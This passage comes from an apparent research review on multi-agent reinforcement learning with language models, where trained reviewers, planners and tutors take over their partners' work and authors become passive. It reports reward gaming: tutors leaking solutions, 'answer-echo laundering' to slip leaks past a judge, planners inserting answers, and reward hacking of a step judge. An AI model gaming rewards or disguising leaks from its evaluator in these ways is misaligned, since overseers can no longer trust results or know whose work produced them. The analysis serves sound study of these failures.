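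In the larger systems, removing the reviewer made no clear difference. For example, at the best checkpoint of the system with 1.7 billion parameters and shared weights, accuracy was 50.5 per cent with the reviewer and 50.6 per cent without it, even though the reviewer had stated the answer before the author did on 73 of 123 repaired problems. The leaked answers may have helped earlier in training, when the author was weaker, but they were redundant by this checkpoint.

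These results fit the toy model, in which a reviewer gains from dictating an answer only when doing so works better than the alternative. Here, the alternative was often another attempt by the author, which succeeded more often in larger models, so larger reviewers had less to gain from dictating. The comparison is rough, because a larger reviewer is also more likely to dictate a right answer.

In a different test, Estornell and colleagues separated the trained author and reviewer and paired each with an untrained partner. The figures below are simple averages of accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks, with a debate between untrained models for comparison.

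| Base model | Debate between untrained models | Only the author trained | Only the reviewer trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 75.1% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

A trained reviewer helped even an author model that had never learned to work with it. The reviewer could have done this by giving good advice or by arguing persuasively for the right option. The results for the trained author are more informative, because they show that it had not become dependent on the trained reviewer. When paired with an untrained reviewer, it kept most or all of the gain from training both models. It should have done badly in that pairing if the trained reviewer had taken over the work and the author had learned only to copy. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages,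 the trained author was also more accurate before it had read any critique.

The pairing results also vary by task. With Mistral, the trained reviewer did as well as or better than the trained author on four of the five benchmarks, while with Llama-3 the trained author did better on all five. Estornell and colleagues did not test how well the trained reviewer answered questions alone, or what happened when its critiques no longer named an option. Either test would have helped show whether the reviewer was advising the author or dictating its answers.

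Xie and colleagues ran a similar test in programming, pairing their trained reviewer with a stronger author, OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 20.61 per cent of the CodeContests problems on its own, 23.03 per cent after one critique from the reviewer, and 25.45 per cent after up to five rounds of critique and revision. The model that became the reviewer had solved only 7.88 per cent before training. A reviewer that weak would have few complete solutions to give GPT-4o, so better advice is the more natural explanation for the improvement.

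The gain did not appear on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 35.36 per cent with critiques from the untrained reviewer and 33.39 per cent with critiques from the trained one. The argument from weakness also depends on training not having made the reviewer a much better programmer, and Xie and colleagues did not test its own programming after training.

### Learning to judge also improves solving

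That assumption is risky because training can improve a reviewer's problem-solving even when the model is rewarded only for judging. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer that had no author to help. They started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and gave it about 40,000 examples. Each contained an image, a question, two answers and a label for which answer was better. The model reasoned about the answers, then chose one or declared a tie. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching the label and the rest on using the right format.

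Training made the model a better judge, as intended, but also made it better at answering questions itself. Its average score across a broad set of visual benchmarks rose from 54.28 to 57.38, and the gain is still about three points without the two benchmarks that test judging. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, its score rose from 22.1 to 30.6. Asking the model to reason before answering doesn't explain the improvement, because the untrained model averaged only 54.37 when asked to do the same. Other researchers had trained four models from the same base to solve problems, and the best of these averaged 56.76, slightly below the trained reviewer.

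One likely reason is that choosing between two answers often requires solving the problem. A reward for correct judgements would then also reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct solutions. In the toy model's terms, training a reviewer to judge can raise k, the share of problems it can solve, and with it the potential reward for dictation. A reviewer trained only to judge won't necessarily dictate, and Wang and colleagues never rewarded theirs for telling another model anything. But a developer can't assume that such a reviewer will remain too weak to write the answer.

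Training to judge helped with solving problems, but all four models trained to solve problems were worse judges than the original model. The original averaged 61.3 on the two judging tests, the four solvers ranged from 32.3 to 59.8, and the model trained to judge reached 68.1. If training on revision success mainly teaches a reviewer to solve problems, its judging may therefore suffer, even if it never passes a solution to the author.

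## Measured takeovers by planners and tutors

The clearest measurements of a supporting model taking over its partner's work come from planners and tutors. Like a reviewer, each writes text for a partner and earns a reward when the partner's final answer is right. In one experiment, this training raised the share of a planner's sub-questions that contained answers from 14 per cent to about 60 per cent. In another, a tutor gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of its dialogues before training and 89.5 per cent after. The two systems differed greatly in how much they gained from the takeover, and neither role is quite the same as reviewing.

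### A planner that filled in the answers

Cao and colleagues built their planner for questions that take several steps to answer, such as "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?" The planner has 7 billion parameters and reads the question along with passages that contain the relevant facts. It writes two to four sub-questions, using "#1" to stand for the answer to the first. A solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers them in order and returns the final answer. In this example, the second sub-question should be "What is the population of #1?" If the planner writes "What is the population of Nepal?", it has answered the first sub-question itself.

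The reward depended only on the final answer. Cao and colleagues ran the training three times with different random seeds, each for ten epochs (passes through the data). They don't state whether the solver also learned, so it's unclear whether this was joint training.

To measure the takeover, they calculated an *insertion rate*, the share of sub-questions that contain a correct answer, including answers to intermediate steps. One of their example questions is which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The planner finds in the passages that Imperial is in Pecos County, Texas, and writes the county's name into its second and third sub-questions. Both count as insertions, although the solver still has to find the final answer, Crockett County. An insertion rate of 60 per cent therefore means that the planner had already done some of the solver's work in 60 per cent of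 the sub-questions, not that it dictated 60 per cent of the final answers.

The rate started at 14 per cent, tripled within one epoch after the fourth, and ended at about 60 per cent. It rose in all three runs, by a factor of two to five. During the same training, accuracy on 200 test questions rose from 24 to 55 per cent. When Cao and colleagues removed the passages, accuracy fell to 5 per cent, so the planner was taking the answers from the passages, not from memory.

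The jump also appeared in the planner's parameters. Cao and colleagues compared the direction of each epoch's changes with that of the previous epoch's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around the fourth and fifth epochs, then fell as the insertion rate levelled off. You would expect this if training had found one rewarded behaviour and kept reinforcing it.

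### How much of the gain depended on the takeover

Cao and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the role prompt's original effect. The insertion rate stayed at 14 per cent, and accuracy rose by only 5.7 points, compared with 31.0 without the penalty. They report that 86 per cent of the gain disappeared, plus or minus 19. The two average gains imply a slightly smaller loss of 82 per cent, since 5.7 is 18 per cent of 31.0.

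The figures differ because Cao and colleagues calculated the percentage of the gain lost in each run and then averaged the percentages, which gives a run that gained little the same weight as one that gained a lot. Suppose one run gains 20 points without the penalty and 1 point with it, a loss of 95 per cent, while another gains 40 points without it and 10 with it, a loss of 75 per cent. The average of these percentages is 85, but the average gain falls from 30 points to 5.5, a loss of 82 per cent.

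Neither method is wrong, and the gap between their results matters less than the spread between runs. With only three runs, 86 plus or minus 19 ranges from two-thirds of the gain to all of it.

Cao and colleagues interpret the lost gain as the part that depended on the planner breaking its role. This would be an overestimate if the penalty also prevented legitimate improvements, and their parameter analysis doesn't rule that out. Under the penalty, successive parameter changes had almost no common direction, with a similarity of about 0.07. They attribute this to the planner having little else to learn, but a penalty that interfered with useful learning could produce the same pattern.

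Their interpretation is plausible because the solver is small. A 0.5-billion-parameter model often can't answer even a well-formed sub-question, so better planning could bring only limited gains. The solver's size also makes the 86 per cent figure a poor guide to systems with stronger solvers.

### A reader that stopped relying on its passages

The second system in the same study answers yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. A model with 3 billion parameters writes a search query, a conventional search program retrieves passages, and another 3-billion-parameter model, the reader, answers the question from those passages. Cao and colleagues describe only the search program as frozen.

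They tested the reader by altering the passages it was given. For the question "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?", the original passages place both mountains in California. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that relies on them should switch its answer from yes to no. A reader that ignored the passages would give the answer that the altered passages support about 51 per cent of the time.

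Before reinforcement learning, the reader followed the altered evidence 86 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues give the rate at the end of training as 54 per cent in their text and 58.9 per cent in their results table. The table's figure is safer to use because it averages three runs at a stated epoch and can be compared directly with the 86.9 per cent that a penalized reader scored at the same point.

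A related test replaced the passages with unrelated ones. The reader had instructions to say when the passages didn't support an answer. The penalized reader did this and answered only 3.0 per cent of questions correctly. The reader trained without the penalty still got 18.7 per cent right, presumably from memory.

Reinforcement learning returned the reader to roughly where it would have been with no instruction to use the passages, rather than teaching it a new habit. The reader's initial score of 86 per cent came after a round of supervised training. Before that training, the model had followed altered evidence 65.9 per cent of the time with the role prompt and 58.0 per cent with a neutral prompt that didn't mention passages. The search program sometimes retrieved the wrong passage, so answering from memory was often the safer way to earn the reward.

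The takeover raised accuracy much less here than it did for the planner. Accuracy at the end of training was 44.7 per cent without the penalty and 38.0 per cent with it, and the penalized reader still improved during training.

The reader writes the final answer itself and doesn't advise anyone, so it is not much like a reviewer. The closest equivalent would be a reviewer that relies less and less on the draft and bases its critique on its own answer.

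### A tutor with and without a penalty for telling

The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained is closer to a reviewer. It has 7 billion parameters and talks to a frozen student model with 8 billion. On average, the tutor could solve 66 per cent of the mathematics problems by itself, and the student 25 per cent. About half the dialogues open with the student's attempted solution and so resemble a review loop with several rounds of critique. In the rest, the tutor speaks first. After the dialogue, the student writes eight final solutions with the whole conversation in its context, so it can copy anything the tutor has told it.

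The reward for a dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

r_sol is the share of the eight final solutions that are right. r_ped comes from a judge model, which reads the dialogue four times, twice to check for leaked solutions and twice to check the tutor's style. It is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue every time, and 0 otherwise. λ is the size of the penalty for a rejected dialogue.

Suppose the tutor gives away the solution, the judge detects this, and all eight of the student's final solutions are right. With λ = 0, the dialogue earns the maximum reward of 1. With λ = 0.5, it earns 0.5, so a dialogue that the judge accepts earns more if the student then succeeds more than half the time. With λ = 1.5, it earns −0.5, which is less than an accepted dialogue earns even if the student then fails every time.

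Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of six penalty settings and tested it on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution:

| Penalty (λ) | Dialogues that leaked the solution | Rise in student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
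| 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

The right-hand column compares the student's success rate before and after the dialogue. With no penalty, the student's success rate rose to about 61 per cent, which is close to the tutor's own 66 per cent and roughly what copying would produce.

The smallest penalty reduced leakage to slightly below its level before training, but it also lowered student success by 5.3 points. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and success, though not consistently. For example, the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 leaked less than those trained with 1.0 and 1.25. The table has one result per setting and no error margins, so these reversals could be chance differences between runs.

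The tutor's gains depended much less on leaking answers than the planner's did on inserting them. Training raised the benefit of tutoring by 24.9 points without a penalty, from 11.3 to 36.2, and by 19.6 points with λ = 0.5. The tutor therefore lost about 21 per cent of its gain, compared with 86 per cent for the planner. Both losses were measured with the unwanted behaviour held near its level before training. The tutor probably lost less because its student was capable enough to benefit from real tutoring, while the planner's tiny solver could benefit little from real planning.

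Removing the reward for student success was a worse option, because a tutor can then avoid leaking by giving little help. A tutor trained only to satisfy the judge leaked in 3.4 per cent of dialogues but raised the student's success by just 7.6 points, less than the untrained tutor had.

Giving away solutions didn't make the tutor noticeably worse at judging them. On a separate benchmark, the tutor trained without a penalty scored 0.65 out of 1 for recognizing whether a solution was correct, up from 0.63 before training, and 0.36 for locating mistakes, down from 0.39. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues' largest reviewers rarely supplied answers but mostly stopped judging them.

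### What counts as a leak

Leakage rates depend heavily on the judge. Macina and colleagues tested a tutor trained with this method, and the model it started from, using a different judge and stricter rules. They counted leaks in 83 per cent of the trained tutor's dialogues and 93 per cent of the original model's. The earlier study had found leaks in only 29.3 per cent of the original model's dialogues. Comparisons within a study, such as the rise from 29.3 to 89.5 per cent, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

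One of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' sample dialogues shows how hard the concept is to pin down. A student presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, tells the student that the answer is 81 and adds, "we're not giving the answer away". When the student repeats 81, the tutor congratulates it for working this out on its own. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the dialogue as good guidance, although the tutor supplied the answer itself and got it wrong.

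Macina and colleagues saw a similar trick, which they call "answer-echo laundering", while developing their own tutors. The tutor states the answer and asks the student to repeat it. This can work even when the final test hides everything the tutor said, because the student's own words remain visible. The trick is less useful if the test uses a new problem. Tutors gave away the solution in 47 per cent of dialogues when the test used the problem the student had just discussed, compared with 31 per cent when it used a new one, although both tutors faced a penalty for doing so. This comparison also rests on single training runs, but it suggests that hiding the supporting model's text does not fully remove the incentive to dictate.

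### When specific advice is the goal

Some researchers want a supporting model to be as specific as possible. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train small "advisor" models to guide larger commercial ones. They reason that customers can't retrain a model they can only reach over the internet, but can train a small open model to instruct it. The larger model stays frozen, and the advisor learns through GRPO from the score of the final output. The method doesn't restrict the form of the advice.

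In one version of this system, a review loop, the larger model writes and the advisor reviews. Asawa and colleagues describe this as changing the advisor's role from generator to verifier. They used it to calculate people's taxes from financial details and the official instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8 per cent right alone, 52.0 per cent with an untrained advisor, and 76.8 per cent with a trained one. The same trained advisor, with no further training, raised the accuracy of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. These improvements are large, although the test set contained only 25 tax profiles.

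Asawa and colleagues argue that improvements carry over to other models because the advice is insightful and easy to interpret. That may be true, but a dictated answer would carry over just as well, since any competent model can copy a number. They don't report how often the advice contained the final tax figure or how well the advisor calculated taxes by itself, so we can't tell from the tax results whether the advisor was reviewing well or dictating answers.

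Their translation experiment shows that a small trained model can be better at a task than the larger model it advises. The task was to translate Kalamang, a language with few written resources, into English. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 by itself and 45.8 with a trained advisor, on a measure of similarity to the correct translation. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to translate without a partner, scored 42.4. An advisor with similar skill could have earned a good reward by passing its own translation to GPT-4o mini.

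The sample advice shows that training can make an advisor either more or less likely to supply the content. In one task, the system had to learn how long a review each user wanted. For a user who wanted ten words on *Frankenstein*, the untrained advisor recommended 500 to 600. The trained advisor recommended eight to ten and supplied an example that the larger model could copy: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." For a user who wanted 1,000 words about *Titanic*, the trained advisor recommended a length and some topics. Its prompt limited the advice to three or four sentences, so it could hardly have supplied the whole review.

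In a software example, by contrast, the advisor dictated less after training. Before training, it responded to a bug report with a four-part plan and a sample fix. Afterwards, it recommended a single search command to find the relevant code. Training rewarded fixing bugs in as few steps as possible. The larger model fixed 61.2 per cent of bugs by itself, in an average of 19.1 steps. With the untrained advisor, it was faster but fixed only 52.6 per cent. With the trained advisor, it again fixed 61.2 per cent, in an average of 14.4 steps. If the untrained advisor's suggested fixes were often wrong, training would have discouraged them, which fits the toy model's prediction that dictation doesn't increase reward for a model that is bad at the task.

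Asawa and colleagues also found no significant improvement on a standard set of mathematics problems when a 7-billion-parameter advisor worked with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that the advisor had no useful knowledge to add. For the same reason, it would have had few useful answers to supply.

Their approach makes sense for a customer who wants better output and doesn't care which model produced it. The tax system is a more awkward case, because an advisor that supplies the figure isn't acting as a verifier.

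Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, are more pessimistic about whether leaked answers help new partners. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions, mostly in mathematics, to make them easier for frozen solvers. They warn that a rewriter that leaks answers will fail catastrophically with unfamiliar solvers, but their results show a milder effect. Without a penalty for leaks, accuracy rose quickly at first and declined later in training. Across two benchmarks and three solvers, including two not used in training, final accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty, but still higher than before reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the rewriter leaked answers, so it's hard to know how much of the difference leaks caused.

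Whether leaked answers help a new partner probably depends on how often they are right. A tax advisor model trained on one narrow task may answer correctly where GPT-5.2 doesn't. A 4-billion-parameter rewriter can offer few correct answers to a 72-billion-parameter solver, and its wrong answers could do harm.

### What carries over to reviewers

A reviewer trained on revision success has the same incentive as the planner and the tutor. The planner and tutor results make it less likely that the answers Zeng and colleagues found in their smallest reviewers' critiques were specific to one experiment. Freezing the partner is not enough to prevent a takeover, since the tutor's leakage tripled even though its student never changed.

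These rates don't carry over to reviewers. The planner was given passages containing the facts, so it could plant an answer without solving anything difficult. Reviewers usually have to work out the answer, unless the designers give them a reference solution. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hint-writing model sees a failed attempt and a reference solution, and it trains jointly with the model that receives the hints. The method rejects hints that leak the final answer or a key intermediate calculation and gives them a fixed negative reward. This precaution shows that the designers expected leaks, but not how common leaks would have been without it.

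Reviewers also differ from planners in having a draft to work with. A planner writes before anyone has attempted the question, so it can plant an answer every time. When a draft is right, a reviewer can get the full reward by approving it, and dictating the answer adds nothing. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues selected problems that the student solved no more than 60 per cent of the time, so the tutor had many more mistakes to deal with than a typical reviewer might. A reviewer working with a strong author could have a low overall leakage rate even if it dictated the answer to every problem the author got wrong. Measuring leakage only on wrong drafts would avoid this distortion.

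How much a takeover helps should depend mainly on how well the author can use an honest critique. If a small author can't act on good advice, like the planner's solver, most of the system's improvement could come from dictation. An author closer in ability to the tutor's student could keep most of the improvement without dictation. This comparison draws on two tasks with different penalties, and nobody has yet tested it by pairing one reviewer with authors of several sizes.

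## How the original author becomes passive

When a supporting model starts to supply answers, its partner may copy them or send empty replies. The best evidence comes from ReMA, a system in which one model plans and monitors while another does the reasoning. During training, the reasoning model's influence on the exchange fell almost to zero.

### The lazy agent problem

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to work together, often on one shared reward. In 2017, researchers described a simple experiment in which one learning algorithm controlled two agents. One agent learned to do the useful work, and the other became what they called "lazy".

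The cause was exploration, in which an agent attempts actions it hasn't yet mastered and mostly fails at first. Once one agent could earn the reward by itself, its partner's attempts mostly interfered and lowered the reward for both. Training therefore made those attempts rarer, and the partner stopped trying before it had learned anything useful.

An author can become passive in the same way. Suppose a reviewer states the right answer and the author writes eight revisions under GRPO. Six copy the answer, and two solve the problem independently, one of them incorrectly. The seven correct revisions each get an advantage of about +0.4 and the wrong one gets −2.6, so copying averages +0.4 and independent work averages −1.1. Training therefore makes independent work rarer, even though it succeeded half the time.

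The scores reverse when the reviewer's answer is wrong. If the six copies and one of the independent attempts fail, the only right revision scores +2.6. An author should therefore learn to copy mainly when the answers it receives are right more often than its own.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among the recurring failures of language model teams. In free-riding, one agent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit under a shared reward. The survey describes this as the direct equivalent of the older "lazy agent" problem.

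### A reasoner that left blanks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied this problem in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent writes a plan or an instruction, a "reasoning" agent carries it out, and the meta-thinker reads the result and decides what to do next. When the meta-thinker signals that the work is finished, the reasoner states the final answer. The agents share weights, and every message in an exchange gets the same credit, based only on the final answer.

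In ReMA, the reasoner corresponds to the author in a review loop. The meta-thinker is partly a planner, because it writes before there is a draft, and partly a reviewer, because it checks intermediate results and can send the reasoner back. The original prompt had no instruction for the meta-thinker to leave the calculations to the reasoner.

After training, the reasoner often sent blank messages or just summarized or copied the meta-thinker's. In one sample problem, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinker worked out the whole answer in its first message, but it accounted for the repeated L and not the repeated E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank reply. The meta-thinker then signaled that the work was finished, and the reasoner returned 2,520.

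A blank reply does no harm if the meta-thinker has already found the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found the blank replies surprising because the agents take turns. Each reply becomes part of what the next agent reads, so you might expect a blank one to harm the final answer, and expect training to discourage it.

### How to measure an agent's influence

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each message affected the next one:

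1. Choose one message in a finished exchange.
2. Record the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the following message.
3. Block the model's attention to the chosen message, in every layer. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, so this hides the message.
4. Record the probabilities again and calculate how far they have shifted, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

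In the coat problem from earlier, the author is about to state the price. With made-up probabilities, say the model gives 198 a probability of 0.9 when the critique is visible. If hiding the critique lowers this to 0.3, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.01, so the critique made almost no difference.

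A blank message has almost no influence by this measure. A copied message should also have little, because the original is still visible when the copy is hidden. But low influence doesn't prove that an agent did no work, since a reasoner that independently confirmed the meta-thinker's answer could score as low as one that copied it. High influence isn't always good either, because a wrong answer has a lot of influence if the next agent adopts it.

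Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' influence and their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Setting | Reasoner's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Substantial | 75.0% |
| After ReMA training | Far below the meta-thinker's | 74.4% |
| ReMA with prompts against trivial replies | Closer to the meta-thinker's, but below the reasoner's untrained level | 75.6% |
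| Training with the full remedy | Rose during training | 78.4% |

The first three scores differ by at most six problems, so the MATH500 results give little evidence that the reasoner's passivity helped or hurt accuracy. The third setting also changed the prompts for both roles. The reasoner was instructed never to send blank or trivial replies, and the meta-thinker was instructed not to concentrate on calculating the final answer. Either instruction could have narrowed the gap in influence.

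The average over seven mathematics benchmarks gives a clearer picture of the cost:

| Size of base model | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | One model trained alone | Pair trained with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.6% | 42.6% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

ReMA training raised the average score at every model size, including the 7-billion-parameter model whose influence Zhang and colleagues tracked through training. The reasoner stopped performing its role while the system's score rose, so this was role drift. Yet the trained pair did worse than one model trained alone, which a comparison with only the pair's own earlier scores would not have shown.

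The ReMA runs eventually failed in a more obvious way. The 7-billion-parameter system's reward dropped to zero after about 150 training steps, and the 3-billion-parameter system collapsed after about 20. The same models trained stably with the remedy.

### Why dividing by turns can favour short exchanges

Zhang and colleagues trace the reasoner's passivity partly to a detail of the training method. ReMA divides each exchange's contribution to training by its number of turns, T, to keep long exchanges from dominating. Let Z be the push that one turn would give the model's parameters without this division. The actual push is then

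g = Z / T

Consider two exchanges that begin identically and earn the same reward. One takes T_S turns and the other takes a larger number, T_L. Let κ be the size of Z in the long exchange divided by its size in the short one. The theorem compares the sizes of the resulting pushes:

size of g in the short exchange / size of g in the long exchange = (T_L / T_S) / κ

The short exchange gives the larger push if κ is less than T_L / T_S. If the short exchange has two turns and the long one has four, that limit is 2. When Z has size 1 in both exchanges, the short one gives a push of 0.5 and the long one a push of 0.25. If the size of Z in the long exchange rises to 1.5, its push rises to 0.375, which is still smaller. At a size of 2 the pushes are equal, and above 2 the long exchange gives the larger push.

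Copying matters here because it tends to shorten exchanges. In the first 20 steps of training, exchanges with blank or copied replies consistently took fewer turns than the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training reinforced these exchanges more strongly and so produced lazy agents. Easy problems could also explain part of the difference in length, though. The meta-thinker may solve an easy problem in its first message, which leaves the reasoner little to add and ends the exchange quickly.

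The theorem also covers only the size of a push, not its direction, so it doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that when both exchanges fail, the shorter one is "penalized less". In the example with equal Z, a failed two-turn exchange gets a push of −0.5 and a failed four-turn exchange gets −0.25, so the shorter one is penalized more.

The divisor is more likely to speed up a takeover that already raises the success rate than to start one. Suppose short and long exchanges each succeed half the time. A short exchange gets a push of +0.5 when it succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, and a long one gets +0.25 or −0.25, so the pushes cancel for both lengths. The model learns to prefer short exchanges only if they succeed more often, and the divisor then strengthens that preference. Short exchanges will succeed more often if the meta-thinker often puts the right answer in its first message.

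### A remedy in three parts

Zhang and colleagues first removed the divisor. This reduced but did not eliminate the problem, so they also rewarded messages for their influence. During training, they compared the probability of the next message with and without the message being scored. A single comparison depends heavily on wording, so they averaged the result over messages that expressed nearly the same idea in other exchanges. The printed formula subtracts the two log-probabilities in the order that would reward the least influential messages. This is probably a notation error, since both agents' influence rose during training.

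The third part addresses a side effect of more active agents. Longer exchanges give the reasoner more chances to make an early mistake and build on it, so Zhang and colleagues taught it to discard its previous messages and start again. To score a restart, they hid those messages and checked whether the final answer became more or less probable. They rewarded the restart if hiding the messages made a right answer more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and penalized it if the effect was the opposite.

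All three parts of the remedy improved accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter system, the full remedy averaged 50.0 per cent across four benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for ordinary ReMA. The average was 45.0 with the divisor left in, 43.6 without the influence reward and 47.2 without restarts. Some of these benchmarks are small. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each part did to make the reasoner more active.

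The remedy changed how the agents handled ELLIPSE. The meta-thinker asked how many letters the word had and which ones repeated. The reasoner found both repeated letters and calculated 1,260, which the meta-thinker confirmed. ReMA's designers wanted this division of labour, but the influence reward does not guarantee it, because both agents receive that reward and a meta-thinker that dictates the answer has a great deal of influence.

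Zhang and colleagues added scores for the quality of each turn, using a separate model that judges steps of mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after only 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

### What shared weights do to the author

ReMA's two agents share weights. Zeng and colleagues found that roles sharing weights don't influence them equally. They measured each role's share of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. If every model call contributed equally, a reviewer that wrote one critique per attempt would supply half the gradient.

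The reviewer usually supplied much more than half in mathematics, because its outputs were shorter. The training method averages the loss over the tokens of each output before combining the outputs. In a 100-token verdict, each token therefore carries 30 times as much weight as a token in a 3,000-token solution. The two outputs still have equal total weight, but the signals from thousands of tokens probably cancel one another more than the signals from a hundred. Zeng and colleagues also measured a voting system, in which three models answer independently and an aggregator writes the final answer:

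| System with shared weights | Role that sets the outcome | Share if all calls counted equally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review loop, mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | Reviewer | 50% | 79–95% |
| Voting, mathematics, 4 billion | Aggregator | 25% | 91–96% |
| Review loop, programming, 0.6 billion | Reviewer | 50% | 52–62% |
| Voting, programming, 1.7 billion | Aggregator | 25% | 15–33% |

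In programming, the roles' outputs were closer in length and the shares were closer to equal.

A small share of the gradient slows the author's learning. Early in training on mathematics, authors with their own adapters scored 4 to 7 points higher on first attempts than authors with shared weights. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in a voting system with 1.7 billion parameters by giving longer outputs more weight. The system then made most of its improvement in 136 training steps instead of 281, and the voters closed more than half of their early gap. The researchers did not run this test on a review loop.

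Slow learning could contribute to passivity, though the two are different. In the toy model, a reviewer gains more from dictation if the author does badly with genuine critiques, and an author that learns slowly will do badly for longer. The earlier leakage counts are inconclusive, because leakage was higher with shared weights in the two larger review loops but lower in the smallest.

The averaging could also encourage blank replies directly. ReMA averages over the tokens in each message too, so when an exchange succeeds, each token in a near-empty reply gets a very large weight. Neither study tested whether this makes blank replies more common.

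Separate weights remove the competition, but they made training unstable. In mathematics, the voting system with 1.7 billion parameters and separate adapters reached 50.9 per cent accuracy at step 190, then fell to 40.7 per cent by step 300. The three voters shared one adapter, and because each voter contributed a full batch of outputs, the algorithm updated that adapter three times per training step. The voters' outputs became more random and more often ran out of tokens. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three updates into one, accuracy kept rising and reached 60.9 per cent at step 470. The shared-weight system that gave longer outputs more weight also fell 14.5 points from its peak, so in both systems faster learning for the voters came with instability.

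A review loop has no parallel voters. Among the loops with separate adapters, only the system with 1.7 billion parameters clearly declined, with its score falling from about 58 per cent at step 260 to about 54 per cent at step 370. The cause is unclear. These declines are not role drift, because the score falls. Each comparison rests on a single training run.

### Cause or effect

The reasoner could become passive first, leaving blanks that force the meta-thinker to do the work. Or the meta-thinker could start supplying the answers first, so that the reasoner has nothing left to do.

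The influence measurements slightly support the second possibility. Under ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose a little early in training, then steadily declined, while the meta-thinker's grew. A reasoner that was lazy from the outset would not show that early rise. But the two curves aren't independent, because once the meta-thinker's message contains the answer, hiding the reasoner's message changes little, even if the reasoner works well.

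Experiments with a frozen partner give firmer evidence. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor learned to give away solutions to a frozen student, so a supporting model can start dictating even when its partner does not grow more passive. The reverse experiment would train an author alongside a frozen reviewer that already dictates. In the toy model, such an author learns to copy, but real authors may not always do so. For example, Estornell and colleagues' author did not become dependent on a reviewer that had learned to argue for specific answers.

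In a review loop, it is easy to mistake another habit for passivity. The smallest system that Zeng and colleagues trained with separate adapters changed as follows:

| Training step | First attempts that were right | First attempts cut off by the token limit | Repaired problems on which the reviewer stated the answer first | Tokens the author wrote per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 51% | 25% | 7,457 |
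| 190 | 14% | 82% | 75% | 9,889 |
| 230 | 10% | 90% | 84% | 10,195 |

The author's first attempts got worse as the reviewer supplied more answers, even though the author was writing more. It had learned to spread its work over several attempts, which did not lower its reward because the reward did not depend on the first draft. A weak first draft is therefore poor evidence of passivity unless the author also stops working on the revisions.

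Researchers could test ReMA's reasoner more directly by pairing its trained version with the untrained meta-thinker, using the new copy of the shared parameters for the reasoner and an old copy for the meta-thinker. If the reasoner started working again, its passivity was a response to dictation, and restraining the meta-thinker might be enough to restore the reasoner. If it still left blanks, it would need retraining as well.

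## How to tell whether the reviewer is writing

An author that copies the reviewer's answer earns the same final score as one that works out its mistake from a good critique. *ReCrit* points out that the score also doesn't distinguish an author that could never solve the problem from one that gave up a right answer under criticism. A rising score doesn't rule out role drift either, since the planner that Cao and colleagues trained became more accurate while it planted more answers.

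The improvement from draft to revision is also weak evidence. On the four tasks Cupiał and colleagues studied, ten attempts with no feedback produced 43 to 56 per cent of the gain that students made with their best teacher.

Detecting role drift therefore means reading the critiques, or changing them and measuring the effect. The seven tests below range from a text search of existing logs, which takes almost no effort, to drafts with planted errors, which someone has to write and check.

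### Searching critiques for the answer

One test is to count how many critiques contain the correct answer, using problems whose answers are known. A match means that the reviewer stated the answer, but the author might have found it without the critique.

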